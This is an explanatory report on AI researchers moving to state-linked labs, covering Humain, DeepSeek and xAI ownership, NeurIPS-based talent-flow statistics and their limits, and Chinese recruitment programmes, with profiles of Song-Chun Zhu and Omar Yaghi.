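# The movement of AI researchers to state-funded and sovereign-backed labs, and what it means for security

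## What is a state-funded or sovereign-backed AI lab?

A state-linked AI lab is an AI research organisation that a government owns, mainly funds or can direct. The term covers state-funded labs, which are funded from public budgets, and sovereign-backed labs, which get money from a state-owned investment fund. Such labs exist in China, the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere, and compete with private companies for senior machine-learning researchers. Some governments have also made it harder for their current researchers to leave.

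These moves matter for security because few people know how to build the most capable AI systems, and they take some of that knowledge with them when they change employers. Most of the moves are lawful and ordinary. A researcher who resigns and takes a better-paid job abroad has done nothing wrong. Breaking a confidentiality agreement in the process is a breach of contract, and copying the old employer's secret files is theft, which is usually a matter for the police. A researcher's nationality or ancestry is not evidence of either.

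### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model can lose the label within months. Developers need computing power, or compute, both to train these models and to run them. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips.

Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds to an input. Weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone who has a copy and enough compute can run the model. Some labs publish their weights to let others do this.

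Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down, such as a sense of which troubled training runs will recover and which to stop. It moves mainly with people, so hiring one person can matter even when no chips cross a border and nobody copies a file.

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Many invest oil revenue. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala have both put money into AI.

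### Five types of lab

The link between a lab and a state can range from the lab being part of the government to the state owning a small stake in a company on another continent.

1. Government research institutes. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon language models, is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. The Beijing Academy of AI, a non-profit institute that China's science ministry and the Beijing city government back, is a Chinese counterpart.
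2. State universities. Tsinghua University in Beijing is one, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi is another. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models builds the K2 and Jais models and has teams in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, so a researcher can go to work for an Emirati university without leaving California.
3. Companies that a sovereign wealth fund owns. Humain, which PIF launched in May 2025, builds data centres in Saudi Arabia and develops the Arabic language model ALLaM.
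4. Private firms over which a state has strong legal or informal power. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that startled the industry in 2025 with a cheap and capable model, is the best-known case.
5. Private-sector labs in which a sovereign fund holds a minority stake, directly or through a company it owns. Elon Musk's xAI is an example. It has gone by the name SpaceXAI since July 2026, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, though most people still use the old one.

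These types overlap. Zhipu AI, for example, grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory and is now a listed company. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhipu's market value was about $95 billion in June 2026. Legal form is also a poor guide to government control, since a government may leave its own institute alone for years and put heavy pressure on a private firm.

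### Three tests of how far a lab is state-linked

A lab's type is less informative than who appoints its leaders, who can compel its staff or take its results, and who funds it.

The power to appoint a lab's leaders matters because those leaders decide what the lab works on, whom it hires and what it publishes. A state that picks the board can redirect the research without passing a law or issuing an order.

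Compulsion is a state's power to demand documents, model weights or work from a lab, or to keep the lab's staff in the country, regardless of who owns the lab. Nearly every state has some power of this kind over companies on its territory, but states differ in how broad the power is and whether a court can stop its use.

Payment is the easiest of the three to measure, but also the easiest to misread. A backer can fund a lab without getting voting rights, in which case it gets a share of the profits and little else. But a lab that cannot pay for next year's chips without one particular backer has good reason to keep that backer happy.

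Each test has to name a state, since a lab can depend on one government's money and answer to another government's law.

#### Humain

Humain is state-linked on every count. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also Saudi Arabia's prime minister and the chairman of PIF, announced the company's launch, according to PIF's statement of 12 May 2025 (PIF, 2025). He also chairs Humain. Its chief executive came from Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of the state oil company Saudi Aramco, according to the Milken Institute's profile *Tareq Amin*. In 2025, Humain's website listed a board that included the ministers of communications and of the economy, the president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, two advisers at the royal court, the governor of PIF and the head of Aramco.

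The state would hardly need to compel a lab with a board like that to hand something over, because the officials who might give a private company such an order already run this lab.

Humain's money also comes from the state. On 1 November 2026 PIF and Aramco closed a deal that left PIF with 51% of Humain and gave Aramco the other 49%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. Both owners have also promised to contribute assets and talent. The OECD policy database's entry *HumAIn* (2026) describes the firm as Saudi Arabia's national AI company and puts PIF's allocation to AI ventures at more than $40 billion, only part of which is for Humain. Humain has been preparing for a possible stock-market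 listing, with no timetable, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). A listing would bring in private shareholders, but the two state owners would lose control only if they sold far more than companies usually float.

#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a harder case. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs it, and until June 2026 all its money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he also founded (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). DeepSeek then took outside money for the first time, in a round of about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). There was talk that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round, but Liang put in some 20 billion yuan himself and, as Jiang reported, became the largest backer.

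DeepSeek raised much more state money four months later, in a second round in October 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the round drew in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) relayed the details in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which put state investors' share of the 105.5 billion yuan at about 27%, compared with 2% in the first round. These investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, which each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan.

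That is a lot of money but a small part of the company. All the second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a joint vehicle, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), which drew on company records. If shares are proportional to contributions, the state investors' part of that is a little under 5%. Their stake carries no votes, according to a Hangzhou news report, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). In the first round, according to the same report, every outside investor except the national AI fund put its money into a partnership that Liang manages, and so gave up its vote. The fund contributed only about 980 million yuan, but it may have left the Chinese state as the only outside investor with a vote at shareholders' meetings.

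Judged by who makes its appointments, DeepSeek looks like a founder's company. Its funding is mostly private, with a growing public part. Its link to the state is strong because the state can compel companies and researchers without owning any shares. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the authorities have restricted foreign travel by some AI researchers.

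People disagree about how much weight to give this. Some can point out that Liang built DeepSeek without state capital and still decides what it does. Others will answer that the state can step in whenever it likes, and that outsiders would probably not hear of it. The definition of a state-linked lab depends on whether a government *can* direct it, so DeepSeek qualifies, though on much narrower grounds than Humain. Calling both "state labs" obscures a difference that a researcher choosing between job offers from the two would notice.

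#### xAI

xAI's tie to the Saudi state is a small financial one. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed it in February 2026, and the investment was converted into SpaceX shares. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg estimates, put the stake at 0.24% of the combined company. The $3 billion was 15% of a $20 billion funding round, so it was not trivial to xAI at the time. It matters much less to SpaceX, which had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025.

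Musk decides who runs the lab. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, one class of shares carries ten votes per share and elects a majority of the board, and Musk holds enough of that class to control the election. He had 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and about 84% by late November, according to *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* by the commentator Parekh (2026). Humain cannot appoint anyone, and a merger with Tesla would probably shrink its stake further. *SpaceX, Tesla Merger Now Anticipated Around End Of Year* (Alois, 2026) expected that merger around the turn of the year.

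The US government has the legal power to compel xAI's staff in the United States. But Humain and xAI are partners in a project for 500 megawatts of AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia, and data centres there are subject to Saudi law. If xAI came to run much of its work there, the Saudi state would gain influence over the company that its 0.24% stake does not give it.

Saudi Arabia does not own xAI, mainly fund it or have the power to direct it, so xAI is not a Saudi state-linked lab under the definition, and a researcher who joins it is not going to work for the Saudi state. It still belongs among the five types because a minority stake can give a state contacts, information and earlier access to technology.

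### The security questions

Whether a move transfers capability depends on what the researcher knows that the new employer does not, and on whether the employer has the chips and staff to use that knowledge. A specialist in very large training runs can do little at an institute with a small cluster. Abdel Azim reported that Humain aims to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, and if it succeeds, the same person could do a good deal more there. At DeepSeek, which already trains strong models, colleagues could apply a newcomer's know-how at once, but they would already have worked out more of it themselves.

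A move can also reduce what outsiders can see, but state ownership does not reliably predict whether it will. The government institute and the state university in Abu Dhabi both release models openly, while many private companies keep theirs closed. SpaceX had to disclose its ownership and finances because it wanted to sell shares in the United States. DeepSeek had still not disclosed the size of its second funding round by 20 November 2026, as Yicai Global noted, and the available figures came from company registers and press reports. Its ownership may soon become easier to follow, since it has hired a broker to prepare a listing in Shanghai. The effect of a given move depends on how the old and new labs compare in how much they publish about their work and whom they answer to.

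A researcher's move can also take their work out of reach of existing rules, because those rules apply to places, companies and contracts, and only loosely to people. If a researcher leaves a Californian company for an employer in Riyadh, American duties on AI developers do not bind the new employer, and the old employer will struggle to enforce a confidentiality agreement there. If the same researcher instead joins MBZUAI's team in Silicon Valley, the employer is Emirati but the researcher works in California, so American courts and export controls still apply.

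## How many AI researchers move to state-linked labs, and how is it measured?

There is no direct count of researchers who move to state-linked labs. China has no official database of the foreign and returning scientists who move there, according to *TOP SCIENTISTS ARE CHOOSING CHINA*. The best available studies look up where researchers with papers at a large AI conference studied and where they work. This method measures stocks (how many researchers a country has at one time) well but flows (how many move in a given year) poorly.

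The studies still allow a rough answer for China. Its share of leading researchers has grown fast, mainly because it educates more of them and more of them never leave. Return migration from the United States is slow, at perhaps 60 people a year among those who publish at the conference, and about half of them go to state universities.

### Where leading researchers work

The largest recent study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They looked at NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine-learning conferences, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Authors submit papers through OpenReview, a website where they also list their career histories. Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang used AI tools with human checks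 to trace more than 10,000 authors from first degree to current employer. The exact number was 10,280, according to Phoenix's AI research institute (凤凰AI研究院, 2026), which summarized a later article by Ma in Chinese.

Between 2022 and 2025, the share of these researchers working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

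The study treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. By that measure, 57% of the researchers came from China in 2025, up from 46% in 2022, and 13% came from the United States. This is only a proxy, since Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who grew up in Sichuan and took her first degree at Princeton, would count as coming from the United States. A first degree also doesn't show a person's citizenship or loyalties.

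MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, ran the two earlier rounds of the study. The 2019 figures below are from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the later ones are from Ma and Yang. "Working" includes graduate students at universities.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
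| Working in China | 11% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Share of the China-educated who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The last row is China's retention rate. It includes people who went abroad and came back, because the study compares only where people earned their first degree with where they work now.

The number of AI researchers working in the United States can grow even as the US share falls. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number working in the United States grew by roughly 60%, while the number in China more than tripled.

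### Are the 2022 and 2025 samples comparable?

The figures are comparable enough to show a large change, but the researchers who produced them used different methods. For 2022, MacroPolo picked 186 papers at random and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is what a random sample of 186 papers would produce. A sample of 867 unrelated authors would have a margin of about 3 points, but co-authors often work at the same place, so the larger figure is more realistic. China's gain of 13.5 points and the US loss of 12.2 points are both well outside the 7-point margin.

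The 2025 sample is twelve times as large, so chance matters much less. Selection bias is the bigger concern, because the sample includes only the 40% of authors whose careers Ma and Yang could trace, and the other 60% may differ. For example, company researchers might fill in less of their OpenReview profiles than doctoral students do.

China's true share would have stayed at 27.1% only if about 18% of the untraced authors were working in China. That is less than half the rate among the traced authors, so it is hard to believe. China's lead over the United States is less certain, since it would disappear if the United States led by a little over 4 points among the untraced authors.

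Other counts also suggest that China and the United States are close. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that The Economist's own analysis of NeurIPS 2025 found that about half of the researchers had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019. Phoenix's institute gives the exact figure as 51%, six points below Ma and Yang's. If 51% is right and China's retention rate is still 69%, about 36% of the researchers work in China, roughly level with the United States. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed all the accepted papers by author affiliation and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs.

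Counting Hong Kong as part of China could also change which country ranks first. MacroPolo counted it that way, and Ma and Yang used the same method. Hong Kong accounted for 7.7% of the papers at another AI conference in 2026, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). If its share at NeurIPS was similar, mainland China was slightly behind the United States.

The starting point is also a little uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang give the 2022 shares as 42% for US institutions and 28% for Chinese ones. The difference may arise because MacroPolo recorded both the country where people worked and the country where their employer was headquartered, which are not always the same. Starting from 42%, the US share fell by about 8 points instead of 12, while China's rise is almost unchanged.

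China's rise is therefore well established. The claim that it has overtaken the United States depends on who is counted, and the evidence fits a tie about as well.

### How much of China's rise comes from people staying or returning?

China's share can grow if the country educates more of the world's researchers, or if it keeps or wins back more of those it educates. A short calculation can separate these two effects.

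1. In 2022, 46% of the researchers had a first degree from China, and 27.1% worked there. The ratio is 27.1 ÷ 46, or about 0.59.
2. By 2025 the share with a Chinese first degree was 57%. At the 2022 ratio, 0.59 × 57 gives about 33.6% working in China.
3. The actual figure was 40.6%. So the larger pool of graduates explains 6.5 points of the 13.5-point rise, and staying or returning explains the other 7.

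The calculation assumes that nearly everyone who works in China was also educated there, and the retention rates support this. In 2025, 57% of the sample had been educated in China, and 69% of that group worked there. Those who did both made up 39.3% of the whole sample and about 97% of everyone working in China. The share for 2022 was also about 97%.

The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. Applying the 2025 ratio (0.71) to the 2022 pool first attributes 5.7 points, or 42% of the rise, to staying or returning, instead of 52%. In either order, the share is roughly half.

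Researchers from other countries are also staying home more often. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 42% of top researchers were foreigners working abroad in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Almost no Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had stayed in India, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample had. In 2025 the retention rate was 77% in South Korea and 89% in the United States, both higher than China's. The rise in China's retention is therefore weak evidence that its talent programmes work. Ma and Yang think the likely causes are the growing number of jobs in China's AI industry and tighter US visa rules.

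### How many return from the United States?

Sheehan and Zhuang come closest to measuring actual moves, because they followed the same people over time. They started with the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at a US institution. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries.

Ten returns among 100 people in six years is about 1.7% a year. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.9% and 3.1%. The study compares only two dates, so it would miss anyone who went to China and came back in between. It also defines a US institution by its headquarters, so a researcher who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's lab in Beijing would probably count as having stayed.

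The annual return rate of 1.7% can be used to estimate how much of the growth in China's share of top researchers came from people returning. In 2022, 38% of the top researchers at US organisations had Chinese first degrees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. They made up about 18% of the whole NeurIPS sample. If 1.7% of them returned each year for three years, China's share would grow by about 0.9 points. Staying and returning together added about 7 points, so most of the growth came from people who had never left. DeepSeek's staff fit this pattern. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of the 356 researchers named on its main papers have never had an affiliation outside China.

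The Chinese-educated share of researchers working in the United States rose by 4 points to about 42% in 2025. If the untraced authors resemble the traced ones, about 3,700 of the 25,677 NeurIPS authors worked in the United States and had a Chinese first degree. At a return rate of 1.7% a year, about 60 of them would go back to China each year, though the uncertainty in the rate alone means the number could be anywhere from 30 to 115.

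Returns may increase. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, a small project still in alpha, groups researchers by the year of their doctorate and puts the typical delay before a return at 7 to 10 years. Recent groups are much larger than older ones, and many of their members have not yet reached that point. Chinese companies also offer far better work than they did in 2019. On the other hand, nearly nine in ten of the 2019 group stayed despite the pandemic, visa trouble and a series of US prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed.

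The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the past year alone, according to a Stanford report cited by Fortune (2026). If both figures are right, about half of the total fall happened in that year. More scholars were still arriving than leaving. The NeurIPS data can reflect little of this decline yet, because many of the 2025 authors chose where to study or work years earlier.

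### What does the 30-to-1 ratio compare?

In October 2026 The New York Times reported a ratio that seems to show how few people move from the United States to China. The Straits Times reprint, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), says that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) went further and said that this one person had moved from the United States to China, which makes it easy to read the ratio as a count of departures in a single year.

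Ma and Yang's ratio is 30 people with a Chinese first degree working in the United States for every one person with an American first degree working in China. It compares stocks, so both groups include people who moved decades ago.

The ratio therefore leaves out most of the people readers might expect it to count. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded the AI company Moonshot in 2023. He is one of the best-known returnees in the field, but he can't be counted in the "one" because his first degree is Chinese. If 60 people like him went home, the only change would be a slight fall in the 30.

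The 30 to 1 ratio also partly reflects how many graduates each country has in the sample. There are about 4.4 times as many researchers with Chinese first degrees as with American ones, so the ratio would be 4.4 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. The Chinese-educated researchers are about seven times as likely to do so.

The ratio has fallen from 46 to 1 in 2022, but the fall means little because the 2022 sample was small. It included about 150 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States, so the "one" in 46 to 1 represented about three people. Two more people in that group would have lowered the 2022 ratio to 30 to 1.

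Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures are stocks too, built up over researchers' whole careers rather than during 2025. About 5,860 people in the sample had a first degree from China and about 4,170 worked there, a difference of roughly 1,700, which is close to the reported loss.

### What do the data miss?

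The data contain little information about seniority, because a first-year doctoral student and the head of a laboratory each count as one author. Counting only first authors makes this worse, since in machine learning the first author is often a student. Xi Chunying (席春迎, 2026) pointed out that a chart widely shared in China in July 2026, which put China ahead of the United States, counted only NeurIPS first authors. In MacroPolo's separate count of the most selective papers, by roughly the top 2% of researchers, the United States was far ahead in 2022, when its lead in the main sample was already shrinking.

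A few senior people can matter more than the average rate suggests. Of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang found, Yang and one other founded companies, and two more took leading roles at large technology companies.

Unpublished work at frontier labs is a more serious gap, because a researcher who stops publishing drops out of the sample. If an American company publishes less, the US share falls even though nobody has moved. If a graduate of a Chinese university joins such a company and publishes nothing, China's retention rate rises, because that person no longer counts among those who left. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022, and Peking University ranked first in 2025. Some of that change may reflect what Google publishes rather than whom it employs.

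Conference data are also a poor guide to who works at these labs. About 42% of NeurIPS authors working in the United States have a Chinese first degree, but only 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese university, according to an analysis by The Economist relayed by Phoenix's institute. The figure may be much higher at Meta. Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that seven of the first 11 researchers the company named for its superintelligence lab in 2025 came from China. These measures differ (country of birth is not the same as country of study), but the figures vary too widely to allow any simple conversion from conference authors to frontier staff.

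Broader headcounts differ even on which country has more researchers. The research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The Stanford report says the United States has by far the most "AI researchers and developers". Much of the difference is probably because the Stanford count includes developers, many of whom never write a paper.

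The biggest gap in these studies is that they do not record whether an employer is state-linked. MacroPolo sorted employers into private companies and academia, which puts Stanford and Tsinghua in the same group. A move within China from a private company to a government institute crosses no border, so it does not appear as a move. The studies also provide little information about the Gulf. Sheehan and Zhuang do not name the countries of the three people who went elsewhere, and a flow of one researcher in 500 would probably not show up in a group of 100.

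### How does the answer change if state universities count?

Of the ten people who returned to China, five became professors at leading Chinese universities, which are state institutions. Two founded start-ups and two took leading roles at technology companies.

If only government institutes and state-owned companies count as state-linked, there may be no moves to such labs among the ten. Including state universities brings the number to five, or about 0.8% of the original group a year, which would be about 30 people a year across all NeurIPS authors. Also including private companies that the Chinese state can direct, such as DeepSeek, probably brings it to all ten, or about 60 people a year across all NeurIPS authors.

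The number of researchers already working at state-linked labs depends just as much on how "state-linked" is defined. Zhang (2025) reported in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* that China had about 52,000 AI researchers in 2024. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a government research body, had 3,453 of them, or nearly 7%. Adding two state universities, Tsinghua (2,667) and Peking (2,123), brings the share to 16%, and China has many more. Tencent and Alibaba, two of the country's largest technology companies, had 992 and 633.

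A consistent count would have to include state universities in other countries too. South Korea's KAIST, which came third in the 2025 ranking, is a public university, and so is the University of California, Berkeley. A researcher who left Google for a chair at Berkeley would then count as having moved to a state-linked lab. Anyone who publishes such a count should list universities separately, so that readers can leave them out.

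## How do Chinese state institutions recruit senior AI researchers?

Chinese state institutions recruit senior researchers mainly by offering a university chair that comes with a laboratory, a budget and students. National talent programmes and city governments add money, and former students and colleagues can make the introduction. One person may come through several of these channels.

Chinese state institutions' offers work best on researchers who already have ties to China. These institutions have recruited some eminent professors, but private Chinese companies seem to have hired more people who have built frontier models.

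### National talent programmes

The best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 under the Communist Party's Organization Department, which oversees personnel decisions. A version for researchers under 40 followed in 2011. The state funded the awards. Employers had to find a job for a foreign recruit's spouse or provide an equivalent local salary, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*. In return, the recruit worked for a Chinese institution full time or for part of the year.

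China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, while US authorities were investigating scientists who had joined it. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that joining a talent programme is not in itself a crime. The problem was that some participants hid their Chinese posts from their American employers.

Two years later China revived the scheme under a new name, according to a Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2023). The main successor is Qiming ("Enlightenment"), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees. It typically pays a signing bonus of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and helps recruits buy a home. Most of those selected have a doctorate and studied at a top US university.

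Reuters' findings suggest that recruitment through Qiming works roughly like this:

1. A headhunter or employer finds a candidate. Recruiters have advertised Qiming on LinkedIn and on ResearchGate, a social network for academics. One headhunting firm promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate.
2. The employer puts the candidate forward. In the city of Huzhou, local governments pay an employer up to 1.5 million yuan if the programme accepts its candidate.
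3. The programme chooses its recruits, but does not publish their names.
4. The recruit moves to China, or decides not to. Zhuji, a small city in the same province, had more than 200 applicants for talent programmes in 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come back to China.

Reuters' sources said that recruits who feared a US investigation could get a job at a Chinese chip company's foreign branch instead of moving to China.

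Most of this evidence is about semiconductors and dates from 2023, so the sums are only a rough guide to what an AI researcher might get today. Outsiders also can't tell how many AI researchers Qiming has recruited, because it keeps its list secret.

### Money from provinces and cities

Provinces and cities run their own programmes alongside the national ones. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) lists schemes, including Shenzhen's Peacock Program, in almost every Chinese province. The list covers programmes that "may pose a threat" to US national security, but it is broad enough to include the Sino-US Fulbright Program, so a scheme's inclusion is weak evidence about the people who took part.

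Zhejiang province launched one of the more generous schemes, the Kunpeng Plan, in 2019. It aimed to attract 200 technology experts in five years and had recruited 48 by June 2022. The Taipei Times reported that the city of Wenzhou advertised support of up to 200 million yuan (about $28 million) per recruit, covering a personal reward, housing and start-up funding.

Few people can have received anything close to that. In 2022, the Wenzhou party office that manages the funding budgeted 85 million yuan for Kunpeng and similar programmes combined, less than half of one full award. Other budgets may have covered part of the awards, but the advertised maximum is a poor guide to a normal offer.

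A city that provides start-up funding presumably expects the recruit to open the laboratory or company there. Cities therefore compete for recruits, and a well-known researcher can use one city's offer to negotiate a better one from another.

### University chairs

Chinese state institutions usually offer a senior academic a university chair. The university pays the salary and sets up the laboratory, largely with public money. The professor works there full time, supervises students and publishes under the university's name.

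For younger researchers, the chance to run their own group early may matter as much as the salary. The semiconductor scientist Jiang Jianfeng left MIT for Peking University and became a doctoral supervisor 18 months after finishing a PhD, according to the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026). Most academics wait eight to ten years to become one. The same list includes Ling Haibin, a computer scientist who left Stony Brook University in New York for a full-time post at Westlake University in Hangzhou.

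Experts from industry can also receive professorships. Chen Ye, who had worked in semiconductors for nearly two decades, became a distinguished professor at Zhejiang University in 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026).

### Part-time and dual posts

Part-time posts let researchers work for a Chinese institution while keeping their jobs abroad. The best-documented example is the contract of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who joined Thousand Talents. According to US prosecutors, Wuhan University of Technology agreed to pay Lieber up to $50,000 a month plus living expenses, and provided more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return, he was to work for the university for at least nine months a year, train its students, and publish papers and apply for patents in its name. The post itself was legal, but Lieber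 was charged with hiding it and the income from it.

These posts can also lead to full-time ones. Lieber moved to a chair at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025. Omar Yaghi (discussed below) was an honorary professor at Tsinghua for four years before moving there.

### Visas

In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers. Applicants do not need a Chinese employer to sponsor them, so they arrive with no obligation to a particular institution. The visa does not include a salary or laboratory. China has also offered foreign researchers large grants over the past two years, according to The Straits Times.

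The K visa probably matters little for senior recruits, because a university that wants a famous professor can arrange the paperwork itself. The visa is more useful to a recent graduate who wants to look for work in China before committing to a job.

### Former students and advisers

Networks of students and advisers help Chinese state institutions recruit because a researcher considering a move can ask someone they trust what the job is really like. A professor who moves can also attract former students, who already know how the professor's group works. These networks cost the state almost nothing and place no formal obligations on recruits.

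Yixin Zhu, for example, finished a doctorate at UCLA in 2018 under Song-Chun Zhu and now directs a laboratory at Peking University, where Song-Chun Zhu also works. Yixin Zhu's website invites postdoctoral researchers to apply, which extends the network to another generation.

### Song-Chun Zhu and the Beijing Institute for General AI

Song-Chun Zhu works on computer vision, the study of how machines can interpret images. Zhu was born in Hubei province in 1968, studied at the University of Science and Technology of China, and earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1996. After short periods at Stanford and Ohio State, Zhu joined UCLA in 2002 and became a full professor in 2006.

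In 2020 Zhu left for Peking University to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that the university was also working with the city of Beijing and the central government to create a separate institute. That institute became the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Zhu has directed both institutes since 2020, according to Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu*. So the offer combined a chair with a new institute that the state backed from the start.

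Zhu is also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national political advisory body. In a January 2025 speech, which CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* translated, Zhu argued that China should not rely only on large language models, which need huge amounts of data and compute. Zhu wanted China to also try other paths, such as modelling human cognition and learning from "small data". *AI gets a mind of its own*, an article that BIGAI sponsored, presents this as a challenge to the dominant approach in AI.

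Zhu's case does not fit well with concerns about losing frontier-model secrets, because Zhu left UCLA two years before ChatGPT came out, had spent a career in universities, and thinks the leading labs are too attached to one method. China gained an experienced research leader who could train others. It gave Zhu a whole institute for a line of research that most companies have passed over, which few American universities could have done.

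### Omar Yaghi and AI for chemistry

Omar Yaghi is a chemist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on metal-organic frameworks, extremely porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide or collect water from desert air. He was born in Jordan to Palestinian refugees, moved to the United States at 15, and had been a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2012.

On 3 July 2026 Yaghi became a full-time chair professor at Tsinghua. As part of the job, he will set up an institute called AIMATRY, short for "AI × Materials × Chemistry", according to Tsinghua University. Its researchers will use AI to design new materials and work out how to make them, aiming to cut development time by a factor of ten. They will work with Tsinghua's College of AI and the university's computer scientists. Yaghi is also expected to help build a teaching programme that combines AI and chemistry.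 Tsinghua's announcement did not give his salary or the institute's budget.

The institute will apply AI to chemistry, and its published plans don't include training general-purpose frontier models. This is easy to miss in headlines about a Nobel winner leaving to lead "an AI institute." Yaghi brings deep knowledge of materials, which could be valuable to industry, but not the know-how of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

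Yaghi had known Tsinghua for years, and it made him an honorary professor in January 2022. He had also trained about 200 researchers, nearly half of them Chinese, as a Berkeley colleague told Ling (2026), in *Nobel-winning scientist Omar Yaghi joins China’s Tsinghua University from the US*. The university's senior party official and officials from Beijing's city government attended the appointment ceremony, according to Tsinghua University's *Appointment Ceremony for Professor Omar M. Yaghi as Chair Professor*. Cities do not usually send officials to welcome a new chemistry professor, so their attendance shows that the appointment mattered beyond chemistry.

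There is some evidence that such hires help the researchers they work with. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford brief on a 2026 working paper, reports that the citation-based quality of Chinese scientists' research rose by about 8% in the year they first worked with a returnee and by about 15% after three years. The study covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences, but not AI, so its findings may be more relevant to what Tsinghua can expect from Yaghi than to the effects of hiring AI researchers.

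### Why do researchers move?

Researchers who leave the United States often complain about money, visas and suspicion. Yaghi told Times Higher Education (*Visa rules making scientists ‘despair’, says China-bound Nobelist*, 2026) that "our budgets are strapped" and that the United States was becoming less generous with visas. He said this left scientists under 30 in despair, and that couples who are both researchers struggled to find posts in the same country.

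These were complaints about the state of science, though, and Yaghi did not give them as the reason for leaving. At Tsinghua, Yaghi spoke of wanting to begin again with more energy and ambition. Such statements are common at appointment ceremonies, so neither set of remarks establishes why Yaghi left.

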